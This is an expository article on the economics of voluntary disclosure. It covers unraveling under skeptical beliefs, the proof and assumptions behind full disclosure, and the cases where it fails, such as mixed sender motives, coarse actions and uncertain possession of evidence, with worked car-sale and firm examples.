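# Unraveling: how skepticism about withheld evidence forces disclosure, and when it fails

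## What a game of voluntary disclosure is

A game of voluntary disclosure, or persuasion game, is an economic model in which one party holds evidence that she can withhold but cannot forge, and the other has to act on whatever she shows him. For example, a used-car seller might have a garage's inspection report that scores the car from 0 to 100. She can show the report to a buyer or withhold it, but she cannot change the score, since the buyer could check it with the garage. If she shows him nothing, he still has to decide what to offer. Economists have applied the same model to company accounts, medical records, restaurant hygiene grades and evidence in court.

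The best-known result about the game is that if the buyer assumes the worst about silence, the seller will show her report whatever the score, even if no law requires it. Economists call this process unraveling. Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed the evidence on health care, education and finance in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* and concluded that real markets often don't behave this way. Much of the theory that followed the unraveling result is about why they don't.

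### Who knows what, and who wants what

The *sender* may hold evidence and chooses what to show. The *receiver* sees what the sender shows, forms a belief and acts. The sender's *type* is whatever she privately knows, which in the car sale is the score.

Chance first sets the car's score, and both sides know the odds. Suppose every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The seller reads the report, then shows it or stays silent. The buyer sees her choice, forms a *belief*, meaning a probability for each score the car might have, and names a price based on that belief. The game then ends, and the two never deal with each other again. The buyer also does not share information with the seller's other customers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, chose this one-off setting because a seller with no reputation to protect has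 the most to gain from misleading people.

The seller wants the highest price she can get, and she wants it just as much with a car that scores 20 as with one that scores 90. The buyer wants his price to match the car. A common way to write this down is to let *t* stand for the score and *a* for the buyer's estimate, which is also the price he pays. The seller's payoff is then *a*, and the buyer's is −(*a* − *t*)², so that his loss grows with the square of his error. A buyer with that payoff does best to name the average of the scores he thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities:

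*a* = E[*t* | what the seller showed].

If the buyer thinks the car is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80, for instance, an estimate of 60 gives an average squared error of 400, while an estimate of 70 gives 500. Competition leads to the same rule without a penalty for squared error, because rival buyers will bid the price up to the car's expected value.

Evidence does not always reveal the type outright. The seller might hold only the result of a brake test, which some bad cars pass. For the game to make sense, both sides then need to agree on which results are better news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, supplied an exact definition: one piece of evidence is more favorable than another if, whatever the receiver believed beforehand, it moves his belief toward higher quality. He proved that this comes down to a comparison of ratios. Write *f*(*x* | *t*) for the probability of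 seeing evidence *x* when quality is *t*. Then *x* is more favorable than *y* exactly when, for every pair of qualities with *t*′ higher than *t*,

*f*(*x* | *t*′) / *f*(*x* | *t*) > *f*(*y* | *t*′) / *f*(*y* | *t*).

Suppose that nine in ten sound cars pass the brake test, and three in ten worn-out cars do. A sound car is then three times as likely to pass as a worn-out one, and one seventh as likely to fail. A pass is therefore better news than a fail for any buyer, whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the car before the test.

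The game also assumes that the buyer knows the seller has a report and that the seller can show it at no cost. *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides by Jiang on how managers communicate with the stock market, lists both as conditions for full disclosure. Most of the ways full disclosure can fail involve dropping one of these assumptions.

### What counts as an equilibrium

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy and each side's beliefs match what the other does. Suppose every seller kept quiet and the buyer paid 50, the average score, for any car without a report. His belief that these cars average 50 would be correct, since sellers of all cars would be silent. But a seller whose car scored 80 would show her report to get 80 instead of 50, so this is not an equilibrium.

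The definition needs a stricter kind of equilibrium than John Nash's, which allows the buyer to ignore every report and pay 50 no matter what. The seller then has no reason to show a report, and because she never shows one, the buyer loses nothing by ignoring them. Milgrom thought this unnatural, since a buyer who received a genuine report would hardly pretend he hadn't read it. He therefore used *sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson had just introduced. In this kind of equilibrium, the buyer must draw some conclusion from any report he might receive, including ones he never expected, and act in his own interest on that conclusion. The seller picks whichever truthful report brings her the most, and the buyer's conclusions have to match how she actually reports.

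### Hard evidence, cheap talk and commitment

*Hard evidence* is a message that a sender can send only if it is true. In the simplest version of the car sale, a seller with score *t* can either show *t* or show nothing. A seller whose car scored 40 cannot show a report of 90. Any seller can stay silent, so the buyer has to consider what silence means. Grossman and Milgrom also let senders make vague statements, as long as they are true, so a seller can claim "at least 60" with a score of 75 but not with a score of 50.

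The rule that the informed party cannot lie needs some means of enforcement. Milgrom mentioned product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. Grossman relied on guarantees. If a diamond merchant states a weight in writing, he must take the stone back if an independent party finds it lighter, and buyers will treat a merchant who refuses to put the weight in writing as having said nothing. Grossman also recognized the limits of this approach. A doctor can prove which medical school he attended, how he ranked there and how many malpractice suits he faces. But he cannot prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has settled what "best" means. Nor can he convey his actual contribution to the study of ulcers, since a patient might need four years of medical school to understand it. Hard evidence therefore includes only those true statements that are easy to check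 and understand.

*Cheap talk* is a message that is free to send and that any sender can send, true or false. Suppose there is no garage and the seller can only announce a score. If one announcement brought a higher price than another, every seller would make it, whatever her car's score. The announcement would therefore carry no information, and the buyer would pay 50 to everyone. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, whose 1982 model is the standard treatment, showed that talk can carry some information when the two sides want nearly the same thing. Suppose a sender wants the buyer's estimate to be exactly 5 points too high. She still cannot convey exact scores, because if the buyer believed them, she would add 5 each time. But the buyer can believe her if she says only "low", "middle" or "high", where "low" covers scores up to about 13, "middle" runs from there to about 47, and "high" is everything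 above. The buyer's estimates are the midpoints of those ranges, roughly 7, 30 and 73. A sender whose car scores 13.3 would like an estimate of 18.3, which is halfway between the estimates for "low" and "middle", so she is indifferent between the two words. Senders with scores just below or above hers prefer the truthful word. With a bias of 5 points, no equilibrium has more than three such words. The interests of a seller who always wants a higher price are much further from the buyer's, so she can inform the buyer only with proof.

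A sender may also choose her disclosure policy before she learns the facts and bind herself to it. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*. Suppose a dealer has 100 cars at a fixed price, 40 sound and 60 faulty, and a buyer will take a car only if it is at least as likely to be sound as faulty. With no information he buys none, and with full information he buys the 40 sound ones. Now suppose the dealer commits in advance to a test that passes every sound car and 40 of the faulty ones, picked at random. A car that passes is sound with probability one half, so the buyer accepts it, and the dealer sells 80. This works even though the buyer knows how the test is designed, but only if the dealer cannot choose which cars pass after learning which are faulty. If she could, she would pass the remaining 20 as well. All 100 cars would then have a pass, and the buyer would buy none.

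This differs in timing from a disclosure game, in which the sender already knows her type when she decides what to show. Jiang's slides likewise distinguish choosing a rule before the information arrives from choosing a message afterward. They also describe an intermediate model, costly misreporting, in which a manager can misreport, but only at a cost. The seller with a report in her drawer is in a disclosure game because she has already read the score, has made no promise about what she will show, and can't falsify the report.

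### Where the idea came from

Voluntary disclosure is much older than the theory about it. Dranove and Jin date the practice in American industry to the nineteenth century. The Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat in 1848. In 1894, the National Board of Fire Underwriters founded a bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical devices for a fee. This gave makers of good equipment a way to distinguish their products. Federal rules requiring disclosure began with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906.

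The theory developed within about four years, in work on rather different practical problems. In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) asked how certification could help people of above-average quality in a market that pays everyone for average quality. Without certification, they can either accept that pay or leave. His examples came from the labor market, and he described certification as a process that "unravels from the top down".

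Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, analyzed tender offers, in which a bidder publicly offers to buy a company's shares, under a rule that the bidder must state the purpose of the purchase. Grossman generalized their result in his 1981 article on warranties. He examined whether a monopolist could hide a new product's quality from customers. He studied disclosure for qualities that an outsider can verify, such as a diamond's weight. When nobody can easily verify a quality, such as how well a factory has built a car, he studied warranties against observable problems, such as a breakdown. There too, customers read an incomplete warranty as a bad sign.

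Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that require a seller to disclose particular facts. He assumed a ban on lying and examined what a duty to disclose would add. If sellers disclose everything voluntarily, the duty adds nothing. Regulators quickly took an interest. In July 1982 the Bureau of Economics at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, circulated a working paper on the subject, Golding (1982), *Disclosure of Product Quality under Imperfect Information*.

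Milgrom named the persuasion game, which he modeled on a salesman talking to a buyer. It was one of four applications of his definition of favorable news, alongside share prices, bonus contracts and auctions. He also had courtrooms and regulators in mind. He asked how well an adversarial system informs the decision maker, and when a buyer should trust a salesman rather than pay for his own research. In one version of his model, the salesman has *N* pieces of data and the buyer can take in only *k* of them. The salesman shows the *k* most favorable, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown.

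Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the unraveling result. Jiang credits Grossman and Milgrom with independent discoveries, though Milgrom noted that his proof was essentially the same as one in an earlier working paper by Grossman. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, start their list with Viscusi and include Grossman and Hart.

### Other things called unraveling

Economists also use "unraveling" for the collapse of a market, a sense close enough to this one to cause confusion. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described a used-car market in which owners know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Suppose that nobody can prove a car's quality, and that each car is worth 80 percent as much to its owner as to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. At a price of 50, owners keep any car that scores above 62.5. The cars still for sale average about 31, so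 buyers will pay no more than that. At that price, owners keep every car above 39, and the process continues until nothing sells. Insurance markets can fail the same way. If an insurer charges everyone the average premium, the healthiest customers leave, and the premium has to rise for those who remain.

In both Akerlof's market and a disclosure game, sellers of the best cars act first, because the average price undervalues what they have. In a disclosure game they prove their cars' quality instead of leaving the market as they do in Akerlof's, so cars sell at prices that reflect their quality. Viscusi presented certification as the alternative to exit, and a later note, *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification*, likens his top-down process to Akerlof's.

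Researchers who study hiring use "unraveling" in a third sense, to describe employers making offers earlier and earlier to get ahead of their rivals, until they are recruiting students long before graduation. This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything.

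## Why assuming the worst forces full disclosure

### The argument with five grades

Suppose the garage gives each car a grade from 1 to 5 instead of a score out of 100, and every grade is equally likely. The rest of the game stays the same.

If the buyer draws no conclusion from a missing report, he pays 3, the average grade, for a car without one. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing their reports. A seller with a 3 gets the same price either way, and sellers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. But the buyer can work this out. If only 1s, 2s and 3s come without a report, he should pay their average, which is 2. At that price the seller with a 3 shows her report, which leaves only 1s and 2s without one and brings the price down to 1.5. Then the seller with a 2 shows hers as well. Only the 1s remain, so the buyer pays 1 for a car without a report, and a seller with a 1 gets the same price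 whether or not she shows hers.

These rounds are steps in an argument, and no time passes between them. In equilibrium the buyer pays 1 for a silent car from the start. A buyer who simply assumes the worst gets the same result, because a price of 1 gives every seller with a better grade a reason to show it. Economists call this assumption a *skeptical belief*. It is accurate, though it may sound unfair to the seller, because only 1s stay silent. A buyer who never gets past the first round and keeps paying 3 will see reports only for 4s and 5s, and will overpay for silent cars by one grade on average.

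Changing how common each grade is changes the prices at each step but not the outcome. If nine in ten cars were 5s and the other grades were equally rare, the price of a car whose seller stayed silent would start at 4.75, and only sellers of 5s would disclose at first. The price would then fall to 2.5, 1.5 and 1. With a continuous range of scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, the price halves each round, from 50 to 25 to 12.5. The tenth price is about 0.1, and later prices approach 0 without reaching it.

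Sellers as a group gain nothing from disclosure. Their average price is 3 whether everyone discloses or nobody does, so the sellers of 1s and 2s lose what the sellers of 4s and 5s gain. The buyer gains because his average squared error falls from 2 to 0.

### The proof

The rounds make full disclosure plausible, but there could be another equilibrium that they never reach. To rule that out, we can take any equilibrium and ask which types are silent in it.

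Suppose that two or more types stay silent, at least some of the time. Call them *s*₁ < *s*₂ < … < *s*ₖ. The receiver's estimate after silence, *a*₀, has to match who is actually silent, so it is a weighted average of these types:

*a*₀ = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ < *s*ₖ.

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, *a*₀ is an average of different numbers and must be smaller than the largest of them, *s*ₖ. But a sender of type *s*ₖ could show her evidence and get an estimate of *s*ₖ, which she prefers to *a*₀, so she would not stay silent. This contradicts the starting point. Different types therefore can't stay silent together, because the best of them would gain by showing her evidence.

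So at most one type stays silent, and it must be the lowest. If a higher type were the only silent one, the receiver would infer her type from her silence, and any lower type would stay silent too to get her price. If no type is silent, the receiver's estimate of a silent sender still cannot be above the lowest type, or the lowest type would prefer silence. In both cases the receiver learns the type exactly and takes silence to mean the lowest type. This is an equilibrium because no type gains from silence when the receiver assumes the worst about it.

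The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If the sellers who say only "at least 60" have different scores, the one with the highest score could get a higher price by proving her exact score. The buyer should therefore treat "at least 60" as 60.

### What the proof relies on

The proof uses six assumptions:

- The sender certainly has the evidence, and the receiver knows it. Otherwise a sender with bad news could pass for one with nothing to show.
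- Showing the evidence is free. A seller with a 2 will not pay a fee of 0.6 to raise her price from 1.5 to 2.
- The receiver can check the evidence. If he can't, it is cheap talk.
- The receiver knows which way the sender wants to push his estimate, and so knows which type is the worst one to assume.
- The receiver's action responds to every change in his belief. The best silent type discloses only because a higher estimate brings her a higher price.
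- The receiver draws the inference, so that his estimate after silence matches the types who are actually silent.

To hold a skeptical belief, the receiver only needs to know the lowest type that could have stayed silent, not how common each type is.

### Worst-case types

A car seller always wants a higher estimate, so it is obvious what "the worst" means. Much of the later theory is about senders with more complicated aims.

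*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) lets several parties make certifiable statements about themselves before they play a game with one another, and gives sufficient conditions for all of them to reveal everything. In a standard example, two firms make the same good, and each chooses how much to produce and privately knows its own costs. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, one firm's cost is known to be 10 per unit, and the other's is either 10 or 40. The first firm makes 30 units if its managers believe their rival has the low cost, because they expect it to produce a lot, and 40 if they believe it has the high cost. A rival whose cost is 10 earns 900 if the managers know it and 625 if they think its cost is 40. A rival whose cost is 40 earns 100 if they know it and 225 if they think its cost is 10. In both cases, the rival wants them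 to believe its cost is low. They can therefore assume that a rival that won't open its books has the high cost, so a low-cost rival will open them.

Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extended the argument to senders whose ideal action depends on their type. For example, a sender who wants an estimate exactly 5 points too high could convey only a rough range with cheap talk, but with hard evidence she reveals her exact score. If her score is 60, her ideal estimate is 65, so she would gain if the receiver believed her score was anywhere between 60 and 70, but lose if he believed it was below 60. No sender therefore gains by staying silent if the receiver assumes that silence means the lowest possible score.

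Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, found a condition that covers all these cases. For any two types *t* and *s*, let *v*(*s* | *t*) be what a sender of type *t* gets when everyone believes she is *s*. She wants to masquerade as *s* if

*v*(*s* | *t*) > *v*(*t* | *t*),

that is, if she does better when others mistake her for *s* than when they know the truth. A *worst-case type* of a group is a member that no other member wants to masquerade as. Among car sellers it is the one with the lowest grade, and in the example of the two firms it is the one with the highest cost.

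Hagenbach and colleagues considered equilibria in which the receiver responds to any unexpected message by settling on a single type. They proved that full disclosure is possible in such an equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

1. For every message, including silence, the group of types that could have sent it has a worst-case type. The receiver can then discourage the message by assuming that it came from her.
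2. Every type has a message of her own that rules out anyone who would want to masquerade as her.

The second condition doesn't require complete proof. A seller with a 3 only has to prove "at least 3", because nobody with a better car wants to be mistaken for her. But if the highest certificate the garage issues is "4 or better", a seller with a 5 can't distinguish herself from a seller with a 4, and the buyer pays 4.5 for both. Sellers with a 3 or a 2 still disclose. Mathis's *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for full disclosure when senders can prove only part of what they know.

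When the evidence is too coarse, senders may add cheap talk to it. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of a firm that can place a job applicant in finance, place him in accounting or reject him. Half of the applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. A degree proves that an applicant is skilled but does not show in which field. Every applicant values a finance job at 2, an accounting job at 1 and rejection at 0. The firm gains 1 from a correct placement and loses 2 from a wrong one, so it would reject an applicant who showed his degree and said nothing else. In the most informative equilibrium, all skilled applicants show their degrees, and talk only partly separates analysts from accountants. Analysts ask for finance, while half of the accountants ask for accounting and half for finance. An applicant who asks for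 finance is then an analyst with probability two thirds, which makes the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting him, and it hires him half the time. Accountants therefore expect a payoff of 1 whichever job they ask for.

The first condition fails only if the types' wishes to masquerade as one another form a cycle. Suppose a finite group has no worst-case type, so that for every member there is another who wants to masquerade as her. If we start with any member and repeatedly move to someone who wants to masquerade as the current one, we must eventually return to a member we have already visited, because the group is finite. The members visited between the two visits then form a cycle with her.

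Extra evidence can prevent full disclosure, but only when there are circles. Hagenbach and colleagues described a sender with four possible types who reveals everything until she can make one more true statement, that she is one of three particular types. Each of those three is a type that another of them wants to masquerade as, so the receiver has no safe way to interpret the statement, and full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium.

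They also found simple conditions that rule out a circle. For instance, there is no circle if, whenever a sender would gain by passing for a higher type instead of a lower one, every sender above her would gain from it too. They used a related condition to study juries whose members share evidence before they vote. If each member's evidence is independent of the others', there is an equilibrium in which they reveal all of it, whether or not the verdict has to be unanimous.

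These results show that a fully revealing equilibrium exists but, as Wu pointed out, not that it is the only one. His own result rules out the others under stronger assumptions: the sender can prove any true statement and always prefers a higher action, and the receiver gets less benefit from each further increase in the action.

### When the receiver does not know what the sender wants

Managers usually want investors to think well of their company, but a manager who plans to buy out the shareholders wants them to think it is worth little. If investors don't know which kind of manager they face, they cannot tell whether a silent manager is withholding bad news or good news.

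Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Half of the senders want a high estimate and half want a low one, and the receiver can't tell them apart. Let *x* be his estimate of a silent sender's quality. Senders who want a high estimate stay silent if their quality is below *x*, and senders who want a low one stay silent if it is above *x*. With *x* = 0.5, the silent senders are the worse half of the first group and the better half of the second. Together they make up half of all senders, and their average quality is 0.5, so the estimate is correct.

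He cannot do better by being more skeptical. If he reads silence as 0, everyone who wants a high estimate will disclose, but everyone who wants a low one will gladly keep quiet. If he reads it as 1, the two groups trade places. The share of senders who are silent is the same for any *x*:

½*x* + ½(1 − *x*) = ½.

Their average quality doesn't depend on *x* either. The silent senders who want a high estimate make up a fraction *x* of the silent group and have an average quality of *x*/2. The rest have an average quality of (1 + *x*)/2. The overall average is

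*x* · *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)/2 = ½.

So 0.5 is the only estimate consistent with who stays silent. The receiver's average squared error is 1/24, compared with 1/12 if he had no evidence and 0 if he had all of it.

Even a few senders who want a low estimate can prevent full disclosure. Let *q* be the share of senders who want a high estimate. The receiver's estimate after silence, *x*, satisfies *qx*² = (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*)², and the share of senders who stay silent is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). If one sender in ten wants a low estimate, the receiver's estimate after silence is 0.25, and 30 percent of senders are silent. If only one in a hundred does, the estimate is about 0.09, and 10 percent are still silent. About nine in ten of the silent senders in this second case are ordinary senders with poor quality, who benefit because the receiver might mistake them for one of the rare senders hiding good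 news.

In *Voluntary disclosure under uncertainty about the reporting objective*, Einhorn (2007) studied such uncertainty as a reason why companies withhold information. The problem is that a sender with quality 0.2 who wants a high estimate and a sender with quality 0.8 who wants a low one would each like to pass for the other, which is a cycle in the terms used by Hagenbach and colleagues.

The receiver may have another way to force disclosure if he can refuse to act. An example from Hagenbach and colleagues can be told as a hospital choosing between two scanners. A consultant has evidence about which one is better for the hospital, but she privately favors one of them, which may not be the better one. The hospital gets 1 if it buys the right scanner and −1 if it buys the wrong one. The consultant gets 1 if the hospital buys her favorite and −1 if it buys the other. If she shows no evidence,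 the hospital has no worst-case type to assume, but it can buy neither scanner. This threat brings out all the evidence if two conditions hold. The hospital must like buying neither scanner at least as much as buying one at random, or it would not carry out the threat. The consultant must also prefer that the hospital buy the scanner she doesn't favor rather than buy neither. If either condition fails, the best the hospital can hope for is that she shows her evidence when it supports her favorite.

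Making the sender's motives public does not always increase disclosure. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, Onuchic (2022) studied a seller who knows how profitable each sale is to her, while the buyer does not. The seller chooses a disclosure rule that steers the buyer toward the more profitable objects. If a regulator makes her profits public, she can no longer steer him this way and may disclose less. The result does not carry over directly to disclosure games, because she chooses a rule rather than deciding whether to disclose a report she has already read.

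### When the sender does not know what the receiver wants

The sender can also be in doubt. A politician deciding whether to publish his tax returns may not know whether voters would rather see a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one that explains why he paid so little tax. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng found that doubt about the audience stops unraveling only if the sender also dislikes risk. A sender who doesn't mind risk can still work out what she would get on average from each disclosure, so the types still have an order, and the ones at the top still want to separate themselves.

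Suppose a firm that is selling securities privately knows how much its income swings from year to year. Its score for these swings, relative to the industry norm, is −3, −1, 0, 1 or 7, each equally likely. Half of investors like swings and pay 20 plus their estimate of the score, while the other half dislike swings and pay 20 minus their estimate. The firm doesn't know which kind of investor it will meet. If only firms with the two extreme scores stay silent, investors estimate a silent firm's score at 2, the average of −3 and 7.

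| Firm's score | Price if it discloses (investor likes swings / dislikes them) | Price if it stays silent | Less risky choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 17 / 23 | 22 / 18 | silence |
| −1 | 19 / 21 | 22 / 18 | disclosure |
| 0 | 20 / 20 | 22 / 18 | disclosure |
| 1 | 21 / 19 | 22 / 18 | disclosure |
| 7 | 27 / 13 | 22 / 18 | silence |

The average price is 20 in every case, so a firm that dislikes risk chooses disclosure or silence, whichever gives the smaller spread of prices. The middle firms disclose and the extreme ones stay silent, and investors correctly infer this from silence. If six in ten investors liked volatility and firms cared only about the average price, that price would be 20 plus a fifth of the investors' volatility estimate. Every firm would then want to seem more volatile, and the usual unraveling would follow.

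Skepticism can still support full disclosure as an equilibrium in this example. If investors assumed that every silent firm had a score of 7, silence would be at least as risky as any disclosure. But if they assume that silent firms are a mix of both extremes, that assumption is also correct in the resulting equilibrium, so they have no reason to change it. Bond and Zeng concluded that silence becomes more likely as senders become more averse to risk. It becomes less likely as receivers do, because receivers bear the risk of not knowing which type they face.

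Suijs (2007), in *Voluntary disclosure of information when firms are uncertain of investor response*, found a similar pattern for a different reason. A firm needs capital from an investor who could instead buy a safe asset or invest in another risky venture. In an equilibrium with partial disclosure, the firm withholds both good and bad news but reveals average news to draw the investor's money away from the safe asset.

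### When the receiver has only a few choices

Now suppose that the price of a car is fixed and the buyer only decides whether to buy. He buys if he expects a grade of at least 3. If nobody shows a report, the average grade is 3, so he buys every car, including those graded 1 or 2. A seller with a 5 could prove her grade, but raising the buyer's estimate would gain her nothing because he already buys her car. The proof therefore fails at the step where the best silent type leaves the group.

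In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) examined games in which the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions. The sender can make any true statement, however vague, and cares only about which action the receiver takes. They showed that an outcome, which assigns one action to each type of sender, can arise in equilibrium if it meets two conditions. Each action must be the receiver's best choice when she knows only that the sender is one of the types assigned to it, and no sender may do worse than she would by proving her exact type. Full disclosure always meets both conditions, but many other outcomes may too.

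When the buyer has only two actions and the range of types is fine enough, the seller can do as well as if she had committed to a disclosure policy in advance. The dealer with 40 sound cars and 60 faulty ones needed a commitment to sell 80, because buyers could not trust her to choose which faulty cars passed. If the faults can be ranked by severity, even though the buyer minds them all equally, the dealer can truthfully say that each of the best 80 cars is among the best 80. Half of those are sound, so the buyer accepts them. She has no reason to say anything more precise about the sound cars, and she cannot make the same claim about the worst 20, so buyers no longer have to trust her to choose which faulty cars pass.

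*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer has three choices. A product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer buys nothing if he expects a quality below ½, the product alone if he expects at least ½ but less than ¾, and the product with an add-on if he expects at least ¾. The seller earns *p* from the product alone and 1 from the product with the add-on.

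If *p* is 0, the seller only cares about selling the add-on. Under full disclosure, she would sell it when quality is above ¾, which is a quarter of the time. In the equilibrium that is best for her, every seller with quality above ½ discloses only that fact. Their average quality is ¾, so the buyer takes the add-on from all of them. Sellers with quality above ¾ would have sold it anyway, so they have no reason to prove more.

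If *p* is 0.5, then in the seller's best equilibrium, sellers with a quality between 5/16 and 11/16 sell the product alone. Sellers above 11/16 sell it with the add-on, and so do those between ¼ and 5/16, even though their product is worse than that of the sellers in the middle. Both groups sell the add-on by truthfully saying that their quality is in one of these two ranges, over which the average is exactly ¾. A seller in the middle range can't make that statement, and since her quality is below ¾, she can't sell the add-on by proving her quality either. The seller's average profit is about 0.56, compared with about 0.38 under full disclosure.

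The sellers' ability to prove their exact type still limits how much they can hide. If *p* is 0.6, then under the policy a seller would commit to in advance, sellers with quality up to 53/64 sell the product alone. That cutoff is above ¾, so some of these sellers would do better to prove their quality and sell the add-on. The policy therefore cannot be an equilibrium. In the seller's best equilibrium, everyone with quality above ¾ sells the add-on.

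A skeptical buyer could still get these sellers to disclose everything. If he treated "at least ½" as exactly ½, he would refuse the add-on, and sellers with a quality above ¾ would have to prove it. This is also an equilibrium. When the buyer can adjust his price freely, any group that makes a vague statement loses its best members, so only skepticism is correct. But when he has only a few actions to choose from, he can also be right to take the statement to mean an average of ¾. Shishkin and colleagues found that the same market can have a fully revealing equilibrium, one in which the seller hides as much as he wants, and others that give him every level of profit in between. Grossman concluded that a duty to disclose adds nothing to a ban on lying, but this does not hold in general for such markets, because a duty would rule out the equilibria in which sellers withhold information.

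## Silence when the sender may have no evidence

Suppose only half of the sellers have taken their cars to the garage, and the buyer can't tell which half. Every score from 0 to 100 is still equally likely. A seller without a report has to stay silent, and her car is worth 50 on average. A seller whose report shows a 20 can therefore hide it and pass for someone who never had one.

The rounds of reasoning now stop early, whereas the price fell toward 0 when every seller had a report. If the buyer pays 50 for a silent car, sellers with scores above 50 show their reports. Half of all sellers are silent because they have no report, and their cars average 50. Another quarter are silent because their scores are below 50, and their cars average 25. The average over both groups is 41.7. At that price, sellers with scores between 41.7 and 50 disclose too, and the average falls to 41.4 and stays there.

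Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this into the standard model. The sender holds evidence with probability *p* and cannot prove that she holds none. The other assumptions stay the same.

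The buyer can't restore full disclosure by assuming the worst. If he offered 0 whenever a seller stayed silent, every seller with a report would show it, and only those without one would stay silent. Their cars are worth 50 on average, so he would be undervaluing them, and a rival buyer could outbid him and still make money. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes such skepticism as inappropriate when sellers may have nothing to disclose.

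### The disclosure threshold

The algebra is simpler if quality runs from 0 to 1. Let *x* be the receiver's estimate after silence. A sender with evidence shows it if her quality is above *x* and hides it if her quality is below, so *x* is also the *disclosure threshold*. Senders without evidence make up a share 1 − *p* of all senders and have an average quality of ½. Senders who hide evidence make up a share *px* and have an average quality of *x*/2. The receiver's estimate has to equal the average over both groups:

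*x* = [(1 − *p*) · ½ + *px* · *x*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *px*].

Multiplying out gives

*p* · *x*² + 2(1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*) = 0.

If we write *s* for √(1 − *p*), the positive solution is

*x* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

A thesis by de Zeeuw, *Voluntary Disclosure*, derives the same threshold for a manager who wants an investor to fund a project. In the solution, a share *s* of all senders stay silent, and a fraction 1 − *s* of these are withholding evidence.

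| Chance that the sender has evidence | Estimate after silence | Share of senders who are silent | Share of silent senders who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The threshold falls slowly because it depends on the square root of the chance that the sender has no evidence. When *p* is close to 1, that chance has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the threshold. Even when the receiver is nearly certain that the sender has evidence, some senders can still withhold it. If one sender in a hundred has no evidence, nine others have evidence and stay silent. For the threshold to fall to 0.01, only one sender in 10,000 could lack evidence.

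The receiver loses less than these counts suggest, because the senders who hide their evidence at *p* = 0.99 all have a quality below 0.09, and he estimates their quality at 0.09. His average squared error is *x*²/3, or about 0.003, compared with 0.083 if he had no evidence from anyone. His error is still 3.3 times what it would be if senders without evidence could prove they had none. Most of the extra error comes from his estimates of those senders, whose quality averages 0.5 but whom he also estimates at 0.09.

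Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives the threshold for any continuous distribution of quality. If *μ* is the average quality, his condition is equivalent to

(1 − *p*)(*μ* − *x*) = *p* · E[max(*x* − *t*, 0)].

The left side is what senders without evidence lose because the receiver suspects them, and the right side is what senders with bad evidence gain by hiding among them. As *x* rises toward *μ*, the left side falls to 0 while the right side rises from 0, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of *x*. There is therefore only one equilibrium, and its threshold is always below the average.

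In one sense, the receiver still assumes the worst. His estimate of a silent seller's score depends on his guess about the cutoff, the score below which sellers hide their reports. A higher cutoff makes concealment a more likely explanation of silence, as *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) notes, and this lowers his estimate. But it also means that the hidden reports are better on average, which raises it. When half the sellers have reports, cutoffs of 25 and 60 both give an estimate of 42.5. The lowest estimate that any cutoff can justify is 41.4, which is also the equilibrium estimate. Smith points out that, in general, the equilibrium estimate is the lowest that any cutoff can justify.

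He also shows that when quality follows a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on its average or spread. If everyone knows that an industry is profitable, investors expect more from its silent companies, and the disclosure threshold rises by the same amount. Some empirical researchers have argued that more profitable companies disclose more, but this model doesn't support that claim when investors already know which companies those are.

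Jung and Kwon described how a manager can reveal that she has been withholding evidence. Suppose half of managers know their company's quality, so that investors value a silent company at 0.41. If investors then learn from another source that one such company's quality is below 0.5, and its manager stays silent, their estimate falls to 0.21. A manager with evidence of 0.3 was better off withholding it before, but now gains by publishing it. Investors will then realize that she had been withholding it, unless she could have obtained it only after the bad news came out.

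How well the model fits depends on whether the receiver is really unsure that the sender has evidence. Smith thinks it suits drug companies, whose clinical trials produce verifiable results at times that outsiders can't predict. He is less convinced by its use for earnings forecasts, because managers surely know something about their company's earnings.

### Proving that there is no evidence

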